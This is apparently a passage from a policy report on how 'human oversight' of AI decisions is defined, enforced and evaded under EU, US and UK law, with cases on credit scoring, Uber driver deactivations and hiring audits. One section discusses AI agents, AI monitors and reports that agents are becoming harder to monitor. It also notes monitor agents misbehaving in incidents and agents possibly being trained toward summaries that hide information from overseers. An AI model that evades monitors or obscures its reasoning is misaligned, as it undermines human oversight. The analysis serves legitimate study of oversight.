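Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever type they had. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, or too little trust in the software, rather than automation bias. Participants overrode recommendations partly to suit their own preferences, including Germans' preference for German applicants and Italians' for Italian ones.

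The experiment in effect tests the strict definition of a human in the loop, along with much of the list in Article 14. No choice took effect without the professional, who could reject any recommendation. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. Professionals with the generic AI had also read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These safeguards did not prevent discrimination. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the overseers had causal power and a fair amount of knowledge, but some lacked fitting intentions. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair.

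Under a definition based on reasons, giving a human the final choice can make a system respond less well to the relevant reasons. If those reasons include the law against discrimination, the fair AI followed them better than the people who could correct it.

The applicants were doing sums for a few euros, so the experiment differs from real hiring. It also mainly compares people who had an AI with people who had none. To find out what review adds, we would want to compare the choices of the people who had an AI with the AI's own choices. Those who had the generic AI followed it so loosely that they probably reduced its preference for men without removing it.

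People can also rely on AI much more heavily. *The Overreliance Trap*, a summary by the company OwnYourAI of an experiment in which 528 people screened job applications, reports that participants copied an AI's racial bias almost perfectly. Participants in both experiments made the final choice but relied on the AI to very different degrees, so a regulator can learn little about how a person will use an AI from knowing that she has the final choice.

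*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. It recommends clear guidance on when to override the AI and continuous monitoring of outcomes. The professionals had asked for such guidance, and also for feedback on whether their decisions were right, without which a reviewer cannot find out that she is making things worse.

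### Why awareness may not be enough

The warning about the generic AI resembles the duty in Article 14 to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this duty is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they see several reasons why it may not reduce that bias.

Psychologists understand automation bias mainly as misplaced attention. Tiredness, workload, task difficulty and screen layout all contribute to it. A reviewer with 1,000 files a day could understand automation bias well and still miss most of the errors. Cutting her workload would probably help more, but it wouldn't necessarily make her more aware of the bias, so a duty worded in terms of awareness does not clearly require a lighter workload. Providers can also easily comply on paper by adding a paragraph about the bias to the instructions.

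Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want courts to read the provision together with the requirement that oversight be effective. On their reading, providers would have to take steps that make the bias less likely and check that they work. Deployers would have a similar duty for whatever they control, such as quotas and training, even though Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. They also want the technical standards for the Act to refer to current research. The best method would be to test each oversight arrangement for the bias, but they expect legislators to be reluctant to require something so costly. They suggest a checklist verified by psychologists instead.

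A warning that succeeds in making reviewers more suspicious can also increase errors. Suppose it makes the reviewer in the first example twice as suspicious, so that she corrects 20% of the errors and wrongly reverses 4% of the sound outputs. She now fixes ten errors but introduces 38, and the total rises from 64 to 78. Article 14 names automation bias but not algorithm aversion, which was the bigger problem in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the omission may reflect a choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as decisions don't shift to machines. Providers would then have a reason to design systems that encourage people to overcorrect. The deployer would bear some of the harm from the resulting errors, as would the people affected by its decisions.

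Enforcement would be difficult, partly because one bad decision rarely proves a bias. A reviewer who approves one wrong refusal may have been careless, misinformed or unlucky. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could check the time stamps on the reviewer's decisions for signs of inattention. They also find a gap in the Act's coverage. Some systems on the high-risk list are exempt from the duties if their provider judges that they pose no significant risk, for instance because they are not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Such a system can still influence people through automation bias, and no authority checks the provider's judgement before launch.

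Complying with the awareness duty would not settle whether a decision counts as automated under the GDPR either. In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the lender's final decision drew decisively on the automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a decision can count as automated under Article 22 even if the person who signs it has real authority and fully understands automation bias. This reading brings Article 22 closer to a definition by results, because it depends on what the person's involvement changes rather than on what she knows.

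### Agents that take many steps

In the cases so far, the reviewer judged one output at a time. AI agents take long sequences of actions, and small risks accumulate. If an agent takes 200 steps on a job and each step has a 0.5% chance of doing harm, the chance of at least one harmful step is about 63%. A user who reads all 200 approval requests and catches half the harmful steps reduces that chance to about 39%. She would have to catch about 95% of them to get it below 5%.

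Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can sustain this. They think overseeing agents makes people worse at it, an instance of Bainbridge's irony of automation. In one study they cite, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Their position paper reports no new experiment, and some of its evidence comes from users' own reports or from other activities, such as writing essays. The paper makes a decline in overseers' skill plausible, but it cites no study that measured the same overseers' skill over a year.

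They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent acts and needs the user to authorise the action while the plan is still unfolding. This difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder.

Mitchell and colleagues don't report how often users approve agents' requests, and a high approval rate would be as hard to interpret as the first bank's 597 approvals out of 600. They propose more revealing measures, such as whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or whether users spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. A deployer could also plant known errors in the agent's work, which is the test a results-based definition would apply to the loan reviewer.

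They also describe how poor oversight could affect the system itself. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would give the user even less information to judge by. They predict this effect but did not observe it. Still, it shows why the second safety goal, keeping people able to correct a system, needs separate evidence. An agent's error rate might stay low for months while its overseers lose the ability to notice a change.

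In some places, AI agents already do too much work for people to realistically approve each step. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post that summarises a letter from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) to the British prime minister. OpenAI reports that each of its researchers directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of 2026. A researcher who did nothing but review would have little more than ten minutes for each hour of agent work.

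Developers therefore use other AI systems as monitors. A monitor reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and tries to block harmful actions before they take effect (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). An agent is monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch its undesirable behaviour. The report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published by AISI, draws on the institute's tests of new models before release. It finds that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

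According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the monitor is typically an advanced AI agent itself. Developers cannot yet guarantee that such agents will always behave as intended, and they have failed to do so in recent incidents, including one during AISI's own testing. A firm that relies on a monitor therefore has to test it too, for instance by planting harmful actions and checking whether the monitor flags them.

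These reports also use "oversight" more broadly than Article 14 does. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which discusses the institute's earlier report from May 2026, includes auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. None of these requires a person to approve individual actions. Article 14 requires overseers to be natural persons, so an AI monitor can't be the overseer, but it can be one of the overseer's tools. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which the monitor detects worrying behaviour, triggering automatic safeguards or human review.

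A person who sees only the alerts must still find a few real problems among many false alarms. Suppose a firm's agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of which would do harm. The monitor flags nine of those ten, but it also mistakenly flags 1% of the harmless actions, or about 1,000. The person who checks the alerts has as many files as the loan reviewer at the second bank, and fewer than one in 100 contains a real problem. If she also recognised only 15% of the real problems, she and the monitor together would stop one or two of the ten harmful actions.

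The causal definition is useful again here. If flagged actions wait until she releases them, she is in the loop for those actions, and a harmful action stays blocked even if she never reads the alert. If they go ahead unless she objects, missing the alert means the harm happens. A firm could hold irreversible actions, such as deleting records or sending money, for approval and let the rest proceed with a log that allows people to undo them. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend limiting what an agent may do without approval and reserving the user's attention for decisions that need judgement.

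Definitions built for single decisions aren't enough to keep people able to correct or stop agents. Having to approve every step wears people out. A catch rate measured step by step leaves out harm that builds up across steps, as when the research leader's agent turned away one student after another. Tracking covers such patterns in principle, but people can test for it only if they can see why an agent acts as it does, and the weakening that Taylor and colleagues report makes this harder. To serve the second goal, a definition would have to include how long it takes to halt every running copy of an agent and how much of its work people can then undo. Experiments on loan files and job applications don't measure either.

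### The same reviewer under each definition

Few of these studies compare definitions directly. To do that, researchers would need some firms to follow one definition and similar firms to follow another, and would then count the errors and time an emergency stop in both groups. Most experiments keep the person's role the same and vary the software, the explanations or the task. They are good evidence that a firm can put a human in the loop and get no safety benefit. They can't show that firms would do less harm under a results-based rule, because firms might train reviewers to pass the test or drop software that was better than their staff.

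The table applies the main definitions to the reviewer who has 1,000 files to review each day. An audit found that the reviewer had made 44 wrong decisions, compared with 40 by the software alone. The last column gives the safety goal a regulator would serve by acting on the verdict.

| Definition | Verdict on the reviewer | Safety goal the verdict serves |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop, strict sense | Yes. No decision goes out until she clicks. | Stopping the system, but crudely: decisions cease if she stops work. It does little to reduce harm. |
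| Human overseer (Baum and Laux) | No. She has too little time to reduce risk substantially. | Both, since an overseer must be able to intervene and must reduce risk by doing so. |
| Control (Manheim and Homewood) | Yes in form. She can block a decision, though she seldom blocks the right ones. | Correcting single decisions. |
| Operational control | Yes. She can intervene in every file. | Correcting single decisions. |
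| Tracking with tracing (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Unsettled. It depends on whose reasons count and on whether anyone responsible understands the software. | Reducing harm, if applicants' reasons count. It does not require a way to stop. |
| Control through limits set in advance (Wood) | Not hers. Whoever sets the software's limits may have it. | Reducing harm within those limits. It does not require a way to stop. |
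| Effective oversight (Sterz and colleagues) | No. She can overrule the software but probably doesn't know enough about each file. | Reducing harm. |
| Error detection (Gaube and colleagues) | Poor. She caught six of 40 errors. | Reducing harm, as long as someone also counts wrong reversals. |
| Synergy (Gaube and colleagues) | No. The bank made more errors with her than without her. | Reducing harm. |

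She meets the definitions that concern her power over a decision, but mostly fails those that concern how she uses that power. None of these results depends on how quickly the bank could shut the software down if it began refusing everyone from one part of town, so a regulator who wants a quick shutdown to be possible would have to test for it separately.

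## How unclear wording is exploited

The reviewer with 1,000 files a day meets some definitions of oversight and fails others, so a bank that can choose the definition can pick one it already meets. People who favour open wording expect it to leave room for good judgement, while critics expect firms to use that room to avoid the rule. The ways companies, courts and regulators have used such wording give some evidence about who is right.

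Most of the evidence shows the effects of unclear wording, not whether firms exploit it deliberately. A firm may escape a duty because its lawyers planned it or because they honestly misread the law, and the applicant is unprotected in both cases. Outsiders can seldom prove a plan, and a pattern that looks like evasion may have an innocent explanation.

### A person who takes a decision outside the law

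Because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a firm can escape it by adding a person. In the *SCHUFA* case, two firms divided the work. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA told her the score and the general method. It kept the factors and their weights secret and said its clients made the actual decisions.

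In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this reading. It would have meant that SCHUFA made no decision, and the lender could have said that its own decision wasn't automated because an employee had signed it. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the score. They relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". They reasoned that counting only the lender's act would risk circumvention of Article 22. The applicant would also be unable to get an explanation of the refusal, because the agency would have no duty to give one and the lender generally wouldn't know the reasons. Scoring that lenders rely on this heavily is therefore unlawful unless one of the article's exceptions applies.

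The judges referred to a risk of circumventing Article 22, but they did not find that SCHUFA or the banks had divided the work to avoid it, and credit agencies existed long before the article.

The ruling also leaves room for argument. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, whether a score counts as a decision was the least clear part of the case, and the judges settled it by accepting the German court's description of how strongly lenders draw on scores. A lender that approved a third of its low-scoring applicants might argue the score isn't a decision. The judgment also concerned a three-party arrangement, so it doesn't directly settle how much a bank's employee must do when the bank runs its own software.

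The Amsterdam courts faced that question in a case about Uber, which had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that software flagged suspicious activity and two members of a risk team then made the final decision, under protocols that required them to consider other facts as well. The district court accepted this account in 2021. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the court found there had been "meaningful human intervention" because Uber had described a specialised team in which two members had to agree.

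In April 2023 the appeal court reached the opposite conclusion about three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver had a personal interview before Uber closed his account, which the judges accepted as a sign of real human intervention.

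Both courts considered the same two-person review, but the district court accepted a description of the procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence that it had made a difference. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the reviews were found to be only symbolic. More precisely, the judges found that Uber had failed to show otherwise. A team that reviewed cases carefully but kept no records could have lost in the same way. The interview is rather weak proof of review, since an employee can listen to a driver and then confirm whatever the software found.

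The wording also affects people's right to an explanation. Drivers for Uber and for Ola, another ride-hailing company, had asked how the companies' software worked, including how it calculated a driver's "fraud probability score". The Amsterdam appeal court granted most of their requests, but held that the GDPR's right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision applies only when the decision is fully automated. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, objects that people also need an explanation when software plays a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes, and notes that Austria's data protection authority had read the provision more broadly in 2020. Under the court's reading, a company that adds a real but minor human step can lawfully explain less than a company with no human involved. Article 86 of the AI Act, which legislators added after Metikoš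 wrote, partly fills this gap. It gives people a right to an explanation of many decisions based on a high-risk system's output, including decisions made by a person.

Uber's later conduct raises the question of intent more directly. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by ADCU, the drivers' union that backed the case, reports that Uber responded to the appeal ruling with more information about its human reviewers but none about the automated part of the process. In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. The judge wrote that Uber "may" be withholding information deliberately to protect its business model, but that isn't a finding that Uber had set up the risk team for show.

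In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked with the Dutch authority, the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, and when it blocked or removed them for low ratings. Uber denied ever automating permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2026) page, and it will appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The regulator found no reviewer at all, so this is not an example of a company using a nominal reviewer to avoid the rules. But the size of the fine shows how much having a human in the process can be worth to a company, which is why courts have to ask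 what that human does.

### Silence that proves nothing

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers who use certain hiring software must have an independent auditor check it every year for race and sex bias, publish the results, and tell candidates about the software. The law covers software that serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision-making". The city's enforcement agency has defined that phrase by three alternatives, and the law applies if an employer does any one of them:

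- relies solely on the software's score, ranking or similar output;
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

Two employers can therefore use the same software, and only one of them will need an audit. Whether an employer needs one depends on how much influence its hiring staff have on decisions. The employer is best placed to know this and is the first to judge it.

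For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing has broken the law, a situation the paper calls "null compliance". The employer may not have used such software, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that it was exempt. It may also have still been looking for an auditor, sent its notices by email, put the documents where half an hour's search wouldn't find them, or had an audit and withheld it. *Null Compliance* therefore rejects the conclusion that about 95% of employers were breaking the law.

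Some employers were certainly silent for innocent reasons. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using the software for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports the same reaction among other employers. The law's supporters may have wanted this. But 23 of the 26 firms that answered the researchers said the law did not apply to them, and nobody outside those firms could check.

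The evidence of intent is better for audits that were done but kept private. Several auditors said in interviews for a companion study that clients had paid them to audit software covered by the law and had then declined to publish the result. If the auditors are right, those clients knew they had a duty and chose not to perform it. They had a motive, because an unfavourable audit could help someone sue for discrimination. The fines for not publishing come to at most $547,500 a year by the study's calculation, and a federal case can cost much more. An employer can avoid the dilemma by never commissioning an audit. Banks have a similar reason not to test their loan reviewers, because the results could be used as evidence of rubber-stamping.

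The published results look suspiciously good. US regulators treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below four-fifths, though auditors said many tools on the market fail that test. Employers may be publishing only the flattering audits, but the study could not prove this.

A later study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found 116 audits in a search that ran until November 2024. They covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. This gap doesn't measure evasion either, because much of that software may fall outside the law's definition.

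People with legal powers can find out more. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies where the city agency had found one problem. According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". The law's wording was only part of the problem, because the city also relied on complaints from job seekers, who had no way of knowing whether software had ranked them.

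### Exemptions in the AI Act

The exemption in Article 6 of the AI Act that Laux and Ruschemeier criticise could work similarly. A provider can use it for a system that does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, or that only carries out a preparatory task, as long as the provider documents its assessment.

A firm that sells software for summarising judges' case files could argue that the summary is only preparation and that the judge decides. But the summary could leave out a vital fact, the danger that Relins and Birks see in police work. The word "materially" doesn't specify how much influence is too much, and the firm has an interest in setting the limit high.

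Legislators partly closed this loophole. A system on the list always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, which under the GDPR means using personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their work performance, economic situation or reliability. A provider of software that scores borrowers or ranks job candidates therefore can't claim the exemption just because a person signs off on the decision. Providers have also had little reason to abuse the exemption so far, because the duties it lifts don't apply until December 2027.

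A second exemption already applies. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest have had to disclose that AI generated it. They are exempt if the text has undergone "a process of human review or editorial control" and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. In *Human oversight the real safeguard as AI content rules come into effect* (Gibson, 2026), Tamsin Mackay, who works in public relations, describes the condition as "substantive" human review. That would be a sensible requirement, but the exemption doesn't include the word, and the Act sets no minimum for the review. A website could therefore claim the exemption after an editor had skimmed a hundred articles in a morning.

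Readers would find it hard to tell if the website's editors had barely read the text. Mackay notes that text from supported Claude models now carries an invisible watermark, which survives copying and editing. The watermark can show that the model was involved, but it can't distinguish text the model wrote alone from text a person has heavily reworked. An investigator would need the editor's drafts or time records, which the publisher holds. A named person or company still has editorial responsibility and must answer for what it publishes, however little anyone read.

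Both exemptions give firms a reason to have a human somewhere in the process. *Humanwashing* criticizes the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, for the same reason. However, there is no well-documented case yet of anyone abusing either exemption.

### Reviews that exist on paper

Sometimes the law or a contract clearly requires human review, and the firm can point to a person who does it. The best-known example is Cigna, a large US health insurer. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures that the company would pay for. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor for refusal. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

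At that rate, all 300,000 refusals would have taken about 100 hours. The second bank's reviewer has 30 seconds per file, 25 times as long as the average for each of those refusals. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off 50 claims took ten seconds, and the system let doctors do this without opening the patients' files.

Cigna replied that the software did not use AI and was a simple sorting tool it had used for years to speed up payment for common, inexpensive tests. It added that the review took place after treatment, so it never stopped anyone from getting care. That is a fair answer to the charge that software kept patients from treatment, but patients could still receive a bill, and the reply doesn't show that a doctor exercised any judgement. On the other hand, the average time doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. If the list was sound, a doctor who read every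 file might usually have reached the same result.

Patients sued in California in July 2023, arguing among other things that their plans promised that a doctor would decide what was medically necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. The judge decided only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case.

The reporters also cited a company document showing that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal against such refusals. If the document is accurate, Cigna knew that most mistakes would go uncorrected. That doesn't show that Cigna intended to refuse valid claims, but it weakens the argument that appeals make up for a quick review.

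The word "decision" in "a doctor's decision" is unclear, even though the phrase sounds exact compared with "human oversight". Everyone agrees who the doctors are and that they clicked, but unless somebody has specified what a doctor must read first, a company can count a click alone as a decision.

### One sense for the public and another for the dispute

In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named a style of argument after the motte-and-bailey castle, where people lived on pleasant open land (the bailey) and retreated to a cramped stone tower (the motte) when attacked. Someone who argues this way makes an ambitious claim until somebody objects, then retreats to a modest one. An expression with a strong and a weak sense makes this easy, because the speaker can switch from one claim to the other while using the same words.

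*Null Compliance* describes several notices in which New York employers told candidates that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools in hiring. A candidate who reads this probably thinks a person will assess her application. If she complained, the company could reply that it had only said that something else counted too, perhaps a minimum number of years' experience. The statement also suggests that the law doesn't apply, which is wrong, because sole reliance is only one of the three ways a tool can fall under it. An employer who gives the software's score more weight than anything else must have the software audited, even if a person makes the final choice.

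Candidates get the wrong impression from these employers, but it would be unfair to assume that the employers meant to mislead them. Columbia News Service described the law as covering employers who "depend solely on AI", so a company's lawyers could have made the same mistake honestly.

BDK Advokati reports that Uber's privacy notice at the time said the company used automated decision-making for purposes such as deactivating users found to have committed fraud. In court, Uber argued that two employees had made those decisions. The two statements are compatible if "automated decision-making" includes decisions made only partly by software, but not if it means decisions with no real human involvement. Uber may have used a broad term in the notice as a precaution, but a driver who read it would have expected no human review.

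Regulators could make such retreats harder by requiring a firm to describe its reviewers the same way to customers, auditors and courts. The description would have to state how much time and what powers the reviewers have, or the firm could still retreat in the same way.

### Where the blame goes

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human in an automated system can similarly protect the system by absorbing blame. When something goes wrong, people hold the nearest operator responsible, even if that operator had only limited control. Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, the public story centred on the operators' mistakes, although poor instruments or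 confusing automation had helped to cause them.

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its safety drivers poorly and done too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

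Vasquez was partly at fault, since watching the road was her job and she could have done it. But Uber had given one person a task that engineers had known for decades people do badly, and she alone faced criminal charges. Nothing suggests that the company put her in the car to take the blame. Elish holds that a person can end up in this position by accident or by design.

Unclear wording makes it easier to shift blame to the overseer, because she can be held to a stricter reading of a duty than her employer was. Before an accident, a firm can satisfy a duty to "monitor" by appointing someone and giving her a screen. After an accident, the same word can be taken to mean that she should have noticed the fault, because in hindsight there is nearly always a moment when she might have.

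After most failures, someone could plausibly claim that the overseer had neglected at least one thing mentioned in Article 14 of the AI Act. Schwemer and Koivisto complain in Verfassungsblog that the Act presumes overseers have almost superhuman capacities. According to Goldenfein, research on human oversight consistently finds a tendency to make people improperly responsible. The Act's defenders could fairly answer that Article 26 obliges the deployer to support its overseers. A reviewer who got thirty seconds per file could use Article 26 to argue that the bank had failed first.

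She would be in a stronger position if the bank had to write down in advance how many errors it expected her to miss. If a test had shown that she caught six of the 40 errors in it, nobody could later claim to be surprised that she missed one.

### How organisations shape the laws that govern them

An organization may not need a cunning lawyer to evade an unclear law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without specifying what employers had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that employers responded by creating visible signs of compliance, such as equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. These showed respect for the law while leaving managers free to run the business much as before.

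In Edelman's account, the signs gradually became the standard by which employers were judged. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended them to one another as good practice, and often exaggerated the legal risk of doing without them. Employees who saw a grievance procedure assumed that their employer was fair and became less likely to sue. When cases did reach court, judges began to treat the procedures as evidence that the employer had not discriminated. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the meaning of the law comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

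*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) tested the last step using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges' deference to such structures grew over the period. Judges deferred most when the people suing had little clout, and when the case turned on features of the organisation that a court couldn't observe directly.

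Both conditions are common in disputes over human oversight. Loan applicants and drivers are usually weaker than the companies they complain about, and a court can't directly observe whether a reviewer was thinking. The first Amsterdam ruling fits the theory well. Uber described a specialised team, protocols and a rule that two people must agree, and the district court inferred from this that the human intervention had been meaningful. The appeal court instead asked what the team had done for each driver, which shows that judges don't have to defer.

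Industry can also influence the wording before a court interprets it. Gerchick and colleagues cite a study of the public comments on Local Law 144, in which Groves and others found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of the software the law covers. That influence was deliberate, but open and lawful, and employers may sincerely have thought that a broader definition would cover harmless tools.

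Edelman's theory doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. A compliance officer can adopt a checklist because other banks use it, an auditor can accept it because it is common, and a judge can accept it because auditors do, without any of them asking whether reviewers catch errors. This makes it hard for a regulator to rely on punishing dishonest firms, because there may be none. The theory has limits. Grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices may have done some good, and a court that realized it had deferred to them in past rulings would still need evidence about the employer in front of it. The equivalent evidence for human oversight is a test of whether reviewers catch errors.

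### Exact rules can be gamed too

Replacing every vague word with an exact one can go wrong, because a company can obey the letter of a rule and still defeat its purpose. The lawyers Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan described this as "creative compliance" in work on accounting and tax published in 1991.

The US energy company Enron later exploited an accounting practice that let companies keep certain partnerships off their books if outsiders supplied at least 3% of the capital. Enron arranged partnerships around that figure to hide debts and losses, and one of them turned out not to have even the 3%. The intent is clear because the company's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, pleaded guilty to fraud conspiracies in 2004. Among the cases about human involvement, only the private audits in New York offer evidence of intent nearly this strong, and that evidence comes from auditors' accounts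 of clients they did not name.

New York's test for hiring software is also quite exact, and an employer can keep within its wording even when the software mostly determines who gets the job. Suppose an employer scores candidates out of ten and gives the interview 35% of the weight, the CV 35% and the software 30%. The software doesn't have more weight than either of the others. But if the interviewers and the people who read the CVs give everyone a seven or an eight, while the software's scores run from one to ten, the interview and the CV together can change a candidate's total by at most 0.7 points, and the software can change it by up to 2.7. The employer still doesn't seem to need an audit, as long as nobody uses the software's score to overrule a human's conclusion.

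The employer may not have planned this, since cautious interviewers often give candidates similar marks. A rule based on how much the software's scores explain the final choices would come closer to what the city wanted to know. But it would require data from every employer, and someone would look for a way around it too.

Unclear wording sometimes helps enforcement too. Because the GDPR does not define "decision", the Court of Justice could treat a credit score as one. An exact definition, such as "the final act by which a lender grants or refuses credit", would have protected the arrangement that the judges rejected. And because no rule said that two signatures were enough, the Amsterdam appeal court could ask whether Uber's reviewers had actually influenced the decisions.

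Vague wording does not always favour the firm. In the European cases, an independent court made the final decision on what the terms meant, and Uber lost in Amsterdam because it had to explain what its reviewers had done. In New York, each employer decided whether the law applied to it, and the city mostly waited for complaints from people who couldn't see the software. The city's more exact wording did not make up for that. The evidence is skewed towards abuses, because firms that use a vague term conscientiously are rarely sued or studied for it. But it suggests that unclear terms are most open to abuse when the firm interprets them first, keeps the relevant facts to itself and expects nobody to check.

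*Null Compliance* recommends taking that first choice away from the employer. A law could cover any system that turns candidates' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. The AI Act's rule on profiling works similarly. Firms would then have to provide human involvement in addition to meeting their other duties, and could no longer use it to avoid them.

This has a drawback, which the study acknowledges. Under the present law, an employer can avoid the audit by actually relying less on the software, and some may have done so. If every employer with a scoring tool had to undergo the same audit, those who let people decide would gain no advantage from doing so. Legislators could restore some of the incentive by offering lighter duties to firms whose records show how often and why their staff depart from the software's ranking. The records would also have to show whether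 those departures were right, because employers who reversed good recommendations just to improve their record would make hiring worse.

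## Who fixes the meaning, and whether a new definition takes hold

If firms shouldn't define "human oversight" for themselves, someone else has to. Legislators, regulators, standards committees and judges have each done part of this work, and their definitions differ.

### The official texts in late 2026

California's privacy agency has written one of the more detailed tests. Its regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and their duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that businesses use to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" in significant decisions, such as those about jobs and housing. A business does this if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if she:

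- knows how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Suppose a recruiter in California confirms 1,000 automated rejections a day, which leaves about thirty seconds for each. She may understand the scores and be free to ignore them, but she can't analyse an application in that time. Her employer would therefore have to tell applicants about the software beforehand. It would also have to let them opt out, unless it qualified for an exception, for instance by offering an appeal to a human. The result could differ for a bank, because the state's law exempts much of the financial data that federal law covers.

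This definition is of the third kind, based on what the overseer can do. It requires knowledge and authority, two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, but it includes no test, such as a minimum time per file or a minimum share of errors caught. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, but the agency dropped those words in 2025 after businesses and politicians objected. An employer can now rely heavily on a score without falling under these rules, as long as a recruiter analyses each application.

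The UK's wording is more open. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". These provisions came into force in February 2026 and replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, stating which kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement.

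The UK regulator's guidance on AI, written before the Act, says that reviewers must weigh the recommendation, consider all the available input data and have the "authority and competence" to go against it. In 2025 the regulator said it would write new guidance on automated decisions. The EU data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22, revised in 2018, use almost the same words. They add that a firm "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and that someone who routinely applies the software's results without influencing them doesn't count as human involvement. These guidelines are still in use but don't bind the courts.

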